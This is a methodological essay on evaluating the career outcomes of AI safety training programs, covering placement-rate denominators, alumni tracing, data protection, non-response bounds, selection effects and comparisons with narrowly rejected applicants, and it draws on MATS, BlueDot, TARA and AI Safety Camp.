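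Reading groups have no obvious denominator for a placement rate. They seldom formally admit participants, and people may sign up and never come, join in week three, or stop coming without notice. Suppose 30 people sign up, 20 come to the first meeting, 12 attend at least half the meetings and eight are there at the end. If two of those eight later get AI safety jobs, the placement rate is 7%, 10%, 17% or 25%, depending on which group is the denominator.

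A reading group could solve this by fixing its list at a set point, as CIRR does. It might include everyone who attended two of the first three meetings and keep that rule for later groups. If attendance is too irregular for that, the organizers should publish the number of people they know went on to something and leave out the percentage. That may disappoint a funder, but a percentage based on the eight people someone remembers would be worse.

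### When to check

Established graduate surveys use a fixed interval after graduation. American law schools report what graduates are doing after about ten months, and British universities' graduates answer a survey after 15 months. Australia surveys graduates twice. The first survey measures employment within four to six months, according to the Australian Government's *Graduate Outcomes Survey* announcement. The follow-up to QILT's *Graduate Outcomes Survey* comes about three years after graduation, when more people have jobs.

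The 2024 MATS survey did not survey alumni at a fixed interval after they finished the program. Alumni of the first program had about two years to find work, while those from summer 2023 had less than one. If a program surveys everyone on the same day, its placement rate will tend to rise when it pauses and fall when it grows, because the share of recent alumni changes.

Six months after a program, most contact details still work and the results can still affect the next grant application, but many alumni are in temporary positions. Someone who leaves a bootcamp in April may be on a summer fellowship in October, and a Talos fellow may still be in the post that Talos funds. By 18 months, most of these positions have ended. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work* (2026), proposes full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome. Counting from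 the decision gives accepted and rejected applicants the same amount of time, which matters when comparing the two groups.

Even 18 months can be too short. Upwardly Global, an American nonprofit that helps immigrants restart their professional careers, found that 65% of the people it coached had a job within 18 months of starting, and that the share leveled off at 88% by the fifth year. Its clients differ from AI safety fellows, but both groups include people changing careers, who may need several attempts to find a job.

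Checking on alumni at a single date also misses people who leave the field. If eight of 20 alumni have AI safety jobs at six months, and by 18 months three of those eight have left the field and three others have joined, the total is still eight and retention looks perfect. The program has helped 11 people into the field, eight of whom are there at 18 months, and a funder might reasonably care about either number.

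Some counts, including TARA's and Talos's, can never go down, because people who have since quit can still count as successes. NACE uses the latest known outcome instead. If a graduate has a job in August but is looking for work again in November, the college reports that the graduate is looking. An AI safety program that records the start and end dates of every role can later calculate how many alumni ever entered the field, how many were in it at 18 months and how long they stayed.

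### Where to look

Surveys are the only practical way to learn some facts the definitions depend on, such as a doctoral student's topic, who pays an independent researcher or when someone received an offer. But people stop answering them. TARA heard from all 19 graduates at the end of the course but had tracked only 15 a year later. CIRR recommends contacting graduates at least monthly, because proof of a job gets harder to obtain over time. NACE advises colleges to start before students leave and to use phone calls and texts as well as email. Monthly messages would probably annoy the alumni of an eight-day bootcamp, but organizers can at least collect personal email addresses, since university and work addresses may stop working when people leave.

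Public profiles can help trace alumni who don't reply. Thomas-Walters points out that anyone can often check on LinkedIn whether a person works at a safety organization, and find their papers in conference proceedings. In a reply under its 2024 report, MATS acknowledged that the survey was incomplete and said it was separately researching where every alumnus worked. Upwardly Global had confirmed 12,242 jobs over 25 years by contacting alumni directly. After LinkedIn matched more than 8,400 of its records, Upwardly Global estimated the true total at 35,000. That estimate is rough because it extends a pattern from the past five years back over 25, but direct contact had clearly missed many people.

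Profiles can be out of date and rarely give hours or contract terms, so NACE advises colleges to treat a LinkedIn profile as a lead and confirm it with the graduate. CIRR is stricter and lets a school rely on a screenshot of a profile only if the graduate has asked it not to make contact, or hasn't answered at least four attempts by two different means. The school then puts the job in the category for short-term, part-time and unknown work.

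For regional programs, the bigger problem is that some alumni are much easier to find than others. LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, and professionals in Japan use the site far less than those in India or Singapore. TARA's list of possible cities for its second round of 2026 included Tokyo, Taipei, Singapore and three cities in India. If organizers searched only LinkedIn, Tokyo could look worse than Bangalore simply because fewer of its alumni have profiles. It would help to search local networking sites and university pages, and to ask a local organizer, who probably knows where most of the cohort went.

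Civil servants are hard to classify even when they are easy to find. A "Policy Officer, European Commission" could be enforcing the rules for advanced AI or working on fisheries. People in security agencies may list nothing. A search of public profiles will therefore tend to undercount placements from policy programs more than those from technical programs, whose alumni usually put their names on papers.

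Governments can avoid both problems by matching graduates to employment records. In Britain, the Longitudinal Education Outcomes data link courses to tax records, so graduates don't have to respond. But according to Discover Uni's *About our data*, the results leave out earnings from self-employment and cover only people working in the UK. A similar system for a French bootcamp would miss independent researchers and anyone who moved to London. It also wouldn't show whether someone's job was related to AI safety, and a small charity is unlikely to get access to tax records.

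Most programs will have to combine a survey with public profiles, and should then report two rates. The response rate is the share of surveyed alumni who replied. The "knowledge rate", as NACE calls it, is the share of alumni whose outcome the program knows from any source. A program that gets replies from 12 of 20 alumni and confirms the outcomes of five more from other sources has a response rate of 60% and a knowledge rate of 85%.

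### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to alumni tracking because a spreadsheet of where named people work contains personal data, even if they posted the same facts on public profiles. The regulation covers programs based in the EU wherever their alumni live, and it can cover programs elsewhere that recruit people in the EU.

A program needs a legal basis for keeping such a spreadsheet, and the two realistic options are consent and legitimate interests. People can withdraw consent at any time and have to give it freely, so a program that makes tracking a condition of admission may struggle to show that the consent is valid. A program that relies on legitimate interests doesn't need anyone's agreement, but it has to show that it has a good reason to track alumni, that it needs the data to do so and that the alumni's own interests don't outweigh that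 reason. If someone objects, the program normally has to stop tracking them.

Either way, the program has to tell people what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. If it gets the data from LinkedIn, it generally has to tell them within a month. The GDPR has some exceptions for research and statistics where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but a program with 20 alumni and their email addresses would find it hard to argue that emailing them is too much work.

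Rejected applicants need more care because they gave their details for an admissions decision, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters recommends asking them for fresh consent or documenting an assessment of legitimate interests. She also recommends replacing names with codes for the analysis and never reporting on an individual. The coded data remain personal data for the program as long as it can link the codes to people.

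For future rounds, she suggests a checkbox on the application form that lets people agree to the use of their data for research. Organizers should add it in advance, because the GDPR also requires them to delete data they no longer have a reason to keep. A program that deletes rejected applications after a year can't follow up with those applicants at 18 months. According to Thomas-Walters, Kairos, which runs the mentorship program SPAR, is building a "consent-first database" of participants and job applicants that could make this easier. Programs in Asia also have to check local law, since countries such as Japan, Singapore and India have their own data protection rules.

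### The alumni who do not reply

However hard organizers try, some alumni won't reply and won't turn up in a search. It is still possible to calculate how much difference they could make. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the placement rate among those who answered. Then people who answered and have placements make up *rp* of all alumni. The share who didn't answer is 1 − *r*. If none of them has a placement, the true rate is *rp*, and if all of them do, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). So:

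*rp* ≤ true rate ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The distance between the two limits is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, so it does not depend on the outcomes people report. The range is 20 percentage points wide with an 80% response rate and 70 points wide with a 30% response rate. If organizers have also confirmed outcomes from other sources, they can use the knowledge rate for *r* instead.

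For TARA's 2025 graduates, *r* is 15 ÷ 19, or 79%, and *p* is 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. The true rate for graduates is therefore between 47% and 68%. For all 21 people admitted, it is between 43% and 71%.

The range for MATS in 2024 is much wider. With a 46% response rate and 78% of respondents in jobs, internships or independent research, the true rate could be from about 36% to 90%. For jobs and internships alone, it could be from 23% to 77%. The survey had almost five times as many respondents as TARA's, but it leaves more uncertainty about the whole group because more than half of the alumni didn't answer.

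These limits hold whatever happened to the people who didn't reply. If those who replied did at least as well on average as those who didn't, the true rate can't be higher than *p*. The range then shrinks to 47% to 60% for TARA's graduates and 36% to 78% for MATS. This assumption is usually reasonable, because people with good news are happier to share it and people who have left the field may ignore emails about it. MATS described a later survey, of 123 alumni in 2025, as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful people. But some successful alumni, such as those working at the EU AI Office, may be too busy to answer a survey.

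Skipped questions cause a smaller version of the same problem. In the 2025 survey, MATS treated a blank answer about funding as "no funding". That makes the funding figure too low if some of those people had grants, while the skew toward successful alumni makes it too high. The result doesn't show which error is larger, so it's better to report blanks separately.

The best way to narrow the range is to pick a random sample of the people who didn't reply and try very hard to reach them. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 50 answer and 35 of those have placements. The true rate is between 35% and 85%. The organizers then choose 15 of the other 50 at random, phone them, ask their friends, and learn what all 15 are doing. If six have placements, the estimate for those who didn't reply is 40%. Averaging that with the 70% among those who did gives an estimate of 55% for everyone. Because 15 is a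 small sample, the plausible range is still about 45% to 67%, but that's less than half as wide as before.

The sample of people who didn't reply has to be random. If organizers phone the people they remember best, they will probably reach those who stayed in touch, who are also more likely to have stayed in the field. Organizers don't need to sample a cohort of 20, since an afternoon or two is enough to phone everyone who didn't reply.

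Weighting takes less work but is a weaker correction. It gives more weight to respondents from groups that replied less often. Suppose a program has 30 students and 30 working professionals. Twenty-five professionals reply, of whom 15 have placements (60%), and ten students reply, of whom two have placements (20%). The overall rate among respondents is 17 out of 35, or 49%. But each group is half of the alumni, so the weighted rate is the average of 60% and 20%, or 40%.

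Weighting works if the students who replied are like those who didn't, so it can't help if students replied because they had found a job. It is also of little use for a cohort of 20, where a weighted figure might depend on two or three people.

Nathwani's *What might lower response rates mean for Graduate Outcomes data* describes two tests of how much non-response affects Britain's Graduate Outcomes survey, which is run by the agency HESA. In 2021 HESA commissioned outside researchers to check whether it needed to weight the results. They compared weighted and unweighted figures and found no evidence of substantial bias. HESA later examined what would have happened if it had stopped collecting answers earlier. With a response rate of 35% instead of 47%, the share of graduates in highly skilled work or further study would have changed materially at only 25 of 271 universities and colleges.

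This is encouraging, but it doesn't justify ignoring non-response in a small program. HESA compared early respondents with a fuller set of respondents, and people who never reply could differ from both. HESA also counted a change as material only if the new figure fell outside the institution's margin of error, which is wide for small institutions. That may be why most of the 25 were large. By the same test, even a large change in the placement rate of a cohort of 20 would not count as material.

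Richard Puttock, commenting on Nathwani's article, worried that some people reply because of the outcome the survey measures. He suggested removing the first 10% of responses to see whether the results change. Training programs can run a similar check by comparing people who answered the first email with those who needed three reminders. If a much smaller share of the late group has placements, the share is probably smaller still among people who never answered.

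### What graduate surveys require before they publish

Discover Uni, the official British website for comparing university courses, publishes employment results only if at least ten graduates answered and the response rate was at least 50%. If one year has too few people, it combines two years or groups related courses, and tells readers when it does. For groups of fewer than about 50 people, it rounds employment percentages to the nearest five. The University of Bath's *Graduate Outcomes survey data usage statement* is stricter about size, barring staff from publishing a percentage of a group smaller than 22.5 people. It also requires a response rate above 50% for external use.

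These rules would have blocked several of the AI safety figures.

| Rule | TARA, 15 of 19 tracked | MATS in 2024, 72 replies (46%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discover Uni: at least 10 replies and a 50% response rate | Meets it | Response rate too low |
| University of Bath: at least 22.5 people and a response rate above 50% | Group too small | Response rate too low |
| NACE goal: outcomes known for 65% | Meets it (79%) | Misses it on survey replies alone |

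The minimum sizes exist partly to protect privacy, which regional programs should take seriously. If a fellowship with 13 participants reports that one is unemployed, the other 12 will probably know who it is. Small programs can combine two or three cohorts before publishing a breakdown, as Discover Uni does. They should also give the raw numbers, such as "nine of 15", because "60%" alone doesn't show how small the group is.

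A response threshold is a crude test of a survey's accuracy. Nathwani points out that a survey with an 80% response rate that missed every unemployed person would be less accurate than one with 40% that included them. Thresholds are also becoming harder for national surveys to meet. HESA's target in *Survey targets* is 60% for graduates from the UK, but Wonkhe's *Graduate Outcomes 2023-24* reports that only 32% of the whole cohort gave a complete response, down from 35% a year earlier. Overseas graduates account for part of the gap. HESA stopped phoning those from outside the EU, and their response rate fell so sharply that HESA dropped its target for them. Regional programs whose alumni scatter across several countries should also expect low response rates if they rely on email.

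Coverage can be much higher when someone requires it. American law schools reported on more than 97% of their 2024 graduates, according to the National Association for Law Placement (NALP). The American Bar Association (ABA) requires schools to report every year, can check their files and makes each dean sign for the data. Schools that can't reach a graduate check other sources, including employers and licensing authorities. AI safety has no accreditor, but a funder could set similar conditions for a grant, such as a list of participants fixed in the first week, a known outcome for at least 80% of them after 18 months, and a separate count of those whose outcome is unknown.

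## Estimating who would have entered the field anyway

To estimate how many alumni a program brought into the field, an evaluator has to subtract those who would have entered it anyway from the total who entered. Tracing all alumni gives only that total.

### How selection raises the placement rate

Let *A* be the share of alumni who have placements and *C* the share among people who didn't attend. Let *A*₀ be the share of alumni who would have had placements if the program had never run. Then:

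*A* − *C* = (*A* − *A*₀) + (*A*₀ − *C*)

Here *A* − *A*₀ is the program's effect on its alumni, and *A*₀ − *C* is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed without the program. Organizers can count *A* and *C*, but nobody can observe *A*₀.

Selection can make a program look worse or better than it is. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Impact Evaluation* (Caliendo 2018) gives an invented example of a training program for low-skilled workers. After the program, 75% of participants have jobs, compared with 67% of a randomly chosen group of similar workers who got no training, so the program's effect is +8 percentage points. Comparing participants with the general population, 78% of whom have jobs, gives a misleading −3, because it adds a selection effect of −11 to the program's effect. AI safety programs select people with advantages, so their selection effect is positive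 and makes them look better than they are.

A program with no effect can report a placement rate of 60%. Suppose a fellowship gets 200 applications and admits 20 people, each of whom would have a 60% chance of working in AI safety two years later without it. If the fellowship doesn't change that chance, an average of 12 of the 20 will be working in the field by then, and about a quarter of such cohorts will have 14 or more, enough to match the 70% that Talos reports. If 10% of the rejected applicants also enter the field, alumni will be six times as likely as rejected applicants to work in it, entirely because of selection.

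Suppose a bootcamp admits 20 people who each have a 10% chance of entering the field, and raises that chance to 30%. It will have six placements on average, half as many as the fellowship. Two of the six would have happened anyway, so the bootcamp has added four people to the field, while the fellowship has added none. A funder who ranked the two programs by placement rate would still fund the fellowship.

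Selection can also make a program seem to improve. If applications double and the organizers still admit 20 people, the average participant will probably be stronger, and the placement rate will tend to rise even if the teaching stays the same.

### Why regional programs are especially exposed

Regional programs have few seats. An ML4Good bootcamp, for example, typically gets 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. The organizers interview around 40 people, partly to check that their motivation is genuine, and applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation. These are sensible ways to fill a camp, but they favor people who are so motivated that they would often keep trying to enter the field if they were rejected.

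Many applicants have also already begun studying AI safety. ML4Good prefers people who have finished something like an online course, so it recruits from people who have shown they will study AI safety without a bootcamp. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that even in an online summer course for newcomers, 29% of students had already completed an introductory AI safety course or reading group. About 90% had had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

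A program can have a large selection effect even if it accepts nearly everyone who applies. AIS Collab Germany, an introductory course of weekly discussion groups, accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in the summer of 2024. But those 83 had chosen to apply, only 60 came to at least one session, and 38 completed the course. Comparing the 38 with the people who dropped out would mostly measure persistence.

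Some of the strongest applicants are volunteers who would organize something themselves if the program didn't exist. In a city with few AI safety programs, the person who most wants a place at a bootcamp may well run the local reading group, and could work through a free curriculum with friends instead. AIS Collab Germany received 372 applications in spring 2025 with little publicity, most of it through established local groups.

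On the other hand, a regional program might make more difference to the people it takes, because someone in Manila who misses out has fewer alternatives than someone in London, who can apply to several other programs nearby. This is plausible for WhiteBox, whose first fellows were on average neutral about becoming safety researchers when they started. It is less plausible for a program that admits only people already looking for a job in the field, because they can also apply for remote programs and fellowships abroad.

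### Recording what people did before the program

The easiest way to improve the estimate is to record what each participant is doing before the program starts. At a minimum, this stops organizers from taking credit for people who already worked in the field.

BlueDot Impact compared how many of its students worked on AI safety before and after the AI alignment course it ran in 2022. It received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed the alumni and looked them up online. It concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

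BlueDot then divided the 105 into two groups. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they had other plans or hadn't made any. After comparing those plans with their survey answers and what they had done since, BlueDot judged that the course had redirected them into the field. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot counted them as accelerated, meaning the course helped them find good roles sooner, and thought the course also made them more effective in those roles.

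The 123 people are 36% of those offered a place (BlueDot rounds this to 37%), and the 20 are 6%. At £440 a student, the course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105 and about £7,500 for each of the 20.

The figure of 20 is a judgment by the organization that ran the course, and it could be too high or too low. BlueDot writes in the body of its study that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in the field, but counts all of them in the conclusion. Some may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made many people think about AI for the first time. The figure could also be too low, because applicants have a reason to sound committed. Some of the 85 may have had vaguer plans than they wrote down, and might not have followed through without the course.

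Growth in the field also inflates any before-and-after comparison. In Caliendo's example, the trained workers' employment rate rose by 15 points, but it would have risen by seven without the training. BlueDot writes that graduates now have far more opportunities in AI safety than they did in 2022. Some of the 105 would have benefited from that growth without taking the course, and a record of their starting point can't show how many.

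BlueDot also says it didn't know who attended each session in 2022 or whether they did the reading. Some of the 123 may therefore have barely taken part, and the course can't have changed the career of anyone who never attended.

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact was still advertising on its website that 25% of its graduates were in impactful roles, but this figure is harder to interpret. On the same page, BlueDot reports more than 10,000 alumni and estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well. If the 25% applied to all the alumni, they would fill about 2,500 impactful roles, a large part of the whole field. The figure presumably covers only recent courses or includes roles outside AI safety, since BlueDot also trains people to work on preventing pandemics. BlueDot doesn't say how many graduates already had such roles before the course, or separate those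 it redirected into the field from those who only entered sooner because of it. A funder can still learn more from BlueDot's study of its 2022 course than from the newer percentage, although the study is old and BlueDot has since rebuilt its courses.

### Asking alumni what they would have done

Many programs ask alumni whether they would have entered the field anyway, because alumni know their own careers best. But alumni can only guess what would have happened without the program. Someone who found a job through a mentor at a bootcamp may give the bootcamp too much credit, because they can't know whether they would have met a similar mentor at another program three months later. Hindsight can also lead alumni to give a program too little credit, for example if they now feel destined for AI safety and forget how close they came to accepting a job at a bank.

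Gratitude makes alumni's answers too generous to the program. They may have made close friends there, and they may still need a recommendation from the people who sent the survey. When MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 21 cited a reference from a mentor. The analysis of that survey calls such answers subjective and treats them as evidence about the upper limit of MATS's impact.

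Even that may overstate what the answers can show. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) examined three American programs for job seekers and welfare recipients that researchers had evaluated with randomized experiments. It used the experiments to estimate which kinds of participants each program had helped most, then checked whether those participants gave the program the most credit. Two of the three programs showed essentially no relationship. The third, Connecticut's Jobs First, showed a modest one, mainly among older participants, and Smith, Whalley and Wilcox suspect this was because its question was better worded.

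Participants seemed to rely on rough signs of success, such as how much help they had received, whether they were doing well now and how much their situation had improved. AI safety alumni are probably better educated than most of these participants, but they have the same signs to judge by. An alumnus with a good job at a well-known organization will tend to credit the program, whether or not it made a difference. If so, halving every self-reported figure wouldn't fix this, because the answers may not separate people a program helped from people it didn't.

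Satisfaction can mislead funders in a similar way. The operators of a digital advice service for farmers extended it from coffee growers in Rwanda to macadamia growers in Kenya. A survey suggested that the Kenyan farmers valued the service, but a randomized trial pointed to low effectiveness, the operators write in NextBillion, a website about business and development.

Vague answer options add to the uncertainty. In its 2024 survey, MATS reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%. Then among 100 people who answered, MATS was responsible for about 16 publications if all 78 chose "possibly" and about 55 if all 78 chose "probably". The 78% can't refer to all the alumni in the survey, because only 68% had published any alignment research. It also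 doesn't show how many of these people would have worked in AI safety without MATS, because the question was about publications.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without pay. The stipend was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. People determined enough to work unpaid, and able to afford it, are probably among the most likely to have entered the field another way. But MATS may still have made a difference to them, because someone might work unpaid if they think no other program would help as much. The survey answers concern taking part without a stipend, so they don't establish what would have happened without MATS.

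Regional programs also get few replies from participants. AIS Collab Germany estimates that 25% to 50% of its participants would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. The 50% comes from about 18 replies among 63 active participants in winter 2023, so it represents roughly nine people. The 25% comes from about eight replies among 60 the following summer, so it represents roughly two. If everyone who didn't reply would have engaged anyway, the shares fall to 14% and 3%. The organizers fairly call their results "indicative rather than definitive". Engaging with AI safety is also much easier than working in it, and someone who would never have read about the subject otherwise may take the course and then return to their old plans.

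Organizers can get more useful answers by asking about a specific alternative, as TARA did when it asked participants how likely they were to finish the ARENA curriculum alone. One MATS alumnus wrote that without the program they would have spent more time learning to code and would probably have worked on the same area of research later. That answer is more useful than a bare "probably" because a reader can see what MATS changed and judge whether the account is likely. MATS also asked whether it had made any outcome worse, and one person replied that the experience had slowed their involvement in the field.

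Asking before the program is even better. Organizers can use the application form to ask what applicants will do over the next year if they don't get a place, and when they expect to start full-time work in the field. Applicants may exaggerate their commitment to impress the organizers, so the best time to ask is after they have accepted a place and before the first session. Their answers will still be guesses, but hindsight won't affect them.

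### Paying an outsider to judge

AI Safety Camp went further and paid Arb Research $10,000 for an assessment, which came out in January 2024. Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. They also researched the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys. These camps were old enough for results to appear, and all three were online, which made them easier to compare.

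Twenty-one of the 101 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects or any follow-up work. Holton and Yagudin treated this as the optimistic estimate. They then removed people who had already done research in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. They considered Fabien Roger, who went on to the research organization Redwood Research, typical of the eight. They credited the camp with a smaller role in the career of another participant, a former Google software engineer who later joined OpenAI's safety team.

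Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the participants who didn't reply, the 17% falls to 1.6% of all 249 participants.

| Measure | People | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety, including side projects | 17 | 24 survey respondents | 71% |
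| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 | 101 tracked participants | 21% |
| Called the camp pivotal | 4 | 24 survey respondents | 17% |
| Plausibly changed direction after the camp | 8 | 101 tracked participants | 8% |
| Called the camp pivotal, with everyone else counted as unchanged | 4 | 249 participants in all camps | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin thought the 8%, not the 71%, was the most reasonable figure. They estimated a 70% probability that future camps run in the same way would turn 5% to 10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. This is probably too confident. With eight cases out of 101, chance alone produces a 70% range of about 6% to 11%, so their range barely allows for the possibility that they misjudged some of the eight.

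People with no research experience could easily have entered the field anyway, because they may already have been determined to, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge. Counting publications could also miss people who went into policy or engineering and published nothing. Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp harmed nobody and that established researchers gained nothing from it. They didn't try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

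The cost estimate is even more uncertain. The summary's range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher comes from the middle two of four calculations. The cheapest camp with the highest success rate gives $6,000, and the most expensive camp with the lowest rate gives $60,000. If the true rate were 1.6%, a camp of 100 people would spend about $38,000 to $188,000 per new researcher.

Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but Yagudin, Leech and the camp's organizers could comment on the assessment before publication. Leech was also among the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher produced by it. Holton and Yagudin disclose all this, and people trying to please a client would be unlikely to publish the 1.6%. Holton had expected almost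 everyone to be already on their way into the field, and was surprised to find several clear cases of people who changed course.

Some commenters questioned whether the result applies to other camps. One objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Holton answered that this was why the main estimate used only three similar ones. But those three were online and fairly small, and the number of participants grew from 32 at the fourth camp to 130 at the ninth. A former participant thought the camp's most important effect was encouraging people to see themselves as researchers, which would work much better in person. If so, the estimate could be too low for a residential bootcamp.

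Few regional programs can spend $10,000 on an assessment when a whole bootcamp costs about €30,000. Several could share one, and Holton thought assessing similar programs together would be more efficient and allow comparisons. Any program can use the cheaper parts of the method by looking up what participants did both before and after the program, asking someone unconnected with it to classify each case, and publishing the low estimate beside the high one.

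### Measuring acceleration in months

Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Holton and Yagudin, argued that counting new researchers misses much of what a program like MATS does. Most participants already want to work in AI safety, and the program helps them become competent researchers much sooner. Learning to do research takes a long time, many people drop out, and good mentors are scarce. Without MATS, Kidd wrote, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. One of AI Safety Camp's organizers agreed that this was the right comparison for MATS but not for the camp, whose participants come from every stage of a career.

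Kidd is right that acceleration deserves credit, but it can mean entering the field three weeks sooner or three years sooner. A program that claims to have accelerated people's entry should therefore estimate by how much.

One way is to add up the months that participants spend working in the field during a fixed period. Suppose a bootcamp follows its 20 participants for 36 months after admitting them. Twelve enter the field, in month 9 on average, and stay. Without the bootcamp, the same 12 would have entered in month 17.

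| | With the bootcamp | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field at month 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Average month of entry | 9 | 17 |
| Months worked by each of the 12 | 27 | 19 |
| Total months worked | 324 | 228 |

The placement rate at month 36 is 60% with or without the bootcamp, so by then the bootcamp has added no people to the field, only 96 months (eight years) of work. If it cost €30,000, each extra month cost about €310, not counting the salaries that employers paid.

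Months gained can be negative. A fellow who could have taken a safety job in March but stays in a fellowship until September has lost six months, although the fellowship may have made them better at the job. A program that counts only the people who entered the field sooner because of it will overstate its effect.

Counting months also lets evaluators compare accelerating people with redirecting them, though a 36-month period leaves out most of a redirected person's career. In the discussion of the AI Safety Camp assessment, Holton tried a discount rate of 20% a year, the default in the model of such programs used by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Each year of research then counts for 80% as much as the year before, so a very long career is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years of research done now. If the same career starts a year later, it is worth 4. Speeding someone up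 by a year is therefore worth one year, a fifth as much as bringing in someone who would never have come.

By this measure, the 20 people BlueDot redirected in 2022 are worth 100 years of research. The 85 it accelerated are worth 85 years if the course sped each of them up by a year, but about eight if by a month. BlueDot doesn't estimate how much it sped them up, so the accelerated group could account for almost half of the course's value or very little of it. The discount rate matters just as much. At 5% a year, a career is worth 20 years instead of five, and redirecting someone is worth 20 times as much as speeding them up by a year. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years will use a high rate, which makes acceleration look better.

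The least reliable input to any such calculation is the date on which people would have started without the program. MATS asked alumni how much it had sped up their publications, and 14% answered one to six months while 10% answered more than six. These answers can't be added up, because "more than six months" could mean seven months or five years. It would be better to ask alumni for the month and year in which they would have started. *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (Mueller and Gaus, 2018) studies a general version of this approach, in which participants estimate what their situation would be without the program and the evaluator subtracts that from their actual situation. The result still depends on what participants imagine, so it is worth checking against the actual start dates of applicants the program narrowly rejected.

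## Comparing alumni with applicants who were narrowly rejected

Alumni can only guess what they would have done without a program. Organizers can look up what alumni are doing now and compare it with what near-miss applicants are doing, meaning those rejected with scores just below the admission cutoff. None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published such a comparison. Organizers can compare the two groups without adjustment, adjust for differences in background, measure any jump in outcomes at the cutoff, or choose among nearly equal applicants by lottery. Each method supports a firmer conclusion than the one before it but is harder for a small program to carry out.

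### A plain near-miss comparison

Thomas-Walters proposes starting with data that programs already have. Organizers would use application scores from a past round to find the people just above and just below the cutoff, then look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publications would be a secondary outcome. This needs no survey and doesn't disturb current cohorts.

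The 20 or so people ML4Good interviews but doesn't admit to each camp are an obvious comparison group. Talos has enough applicants to compare admitted and rejected people whose scores were almost identical. TARA rejected only 25 people in its first round, so it would have to use nearly all of them, strong and weak. AIS Collab Germany accepted almost everyone in summer 2024, so it can't make the comparison for that round.

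Before they look anyone up, organizers should publish their definition of a placement and how far below the cutoff a near-miss can be. Otherwise, a program could calculate the results privately and release them only if they looked good. Ideally, someone who doesn't know who got in then searches for everyone in the same way. Alumni often mention the program on their profiles, so the searcher will sometimes learn who got in. But using the same method for everyone still prevents organizers from tracing alumni through friends and group chats while only briefly checking LinkedIn for rejected applicants.

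If ten of 20 alumni and six of 20 narrowly rejected applicants work in the field, the difference is 20 percentage points. That figure combines the program's effect on people near the cutoff with any remaining selection effect. Thomas-Walters argues that little selection effect remains, because rankings are noisy. Her main evidence comes from LawrenceC's post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, in which a senior researcher looked back at ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating of their promise changed by only 0.05 points over time on a ten-point scale, but changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

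If ratings often change by a point or more, a half-point gap between the last applicant admitted and the first rejected means little. But these were one researcher's ratings of research promise, and programs also select on other things. ML4Good's interviews last about 15 minutes, and Oliveira told Gaspar that candidates' plans and intentions matter more in them than technical background. So two equally talented applicants can still differ in how likely they are to enter the field without the camp.

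Before they look up any outcomes, organizers can check whether alumni and narrowly rejected applicants (near-misses) were similar when they applied. If two people scored each application, organizers can see how often their scores differed by more than the gap in scores between the groups. They can also compare what alumni and near-misses had done before applying. If 80% of the alumni had already finished an AI safety course and only 40% of the near-misses had, the groups weren't equal to begin with.

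### Matching on background

Matching corrects for differences recorded on the application form. The organizers list the facts that probably affect both admission and later careers, such as earlier courses, work experience and whether the person was looking for a job. They then compare each alumnus with rejected applicants who gave similar answers.

Suppose 16 of 20 alumni and eight of 20 near-misses had taken a course before applying.

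| | Alumni with placements | Near-misses with placements |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken a course | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Had not | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Everyone | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The unadjusted difference is 20 points. If 80% of the near-misses had taken a course, as 80% of the alumni had, their expected rate would be 0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 16.7%, or about 33%, and the difference would shrink to 12 points. That 12-point difference is the program's effect on its alumni only if nothing else that influenced admission also influenced their careers. With 20 alumni, organizers can adjust for at most two or three facts before they run out of similar people to compare.

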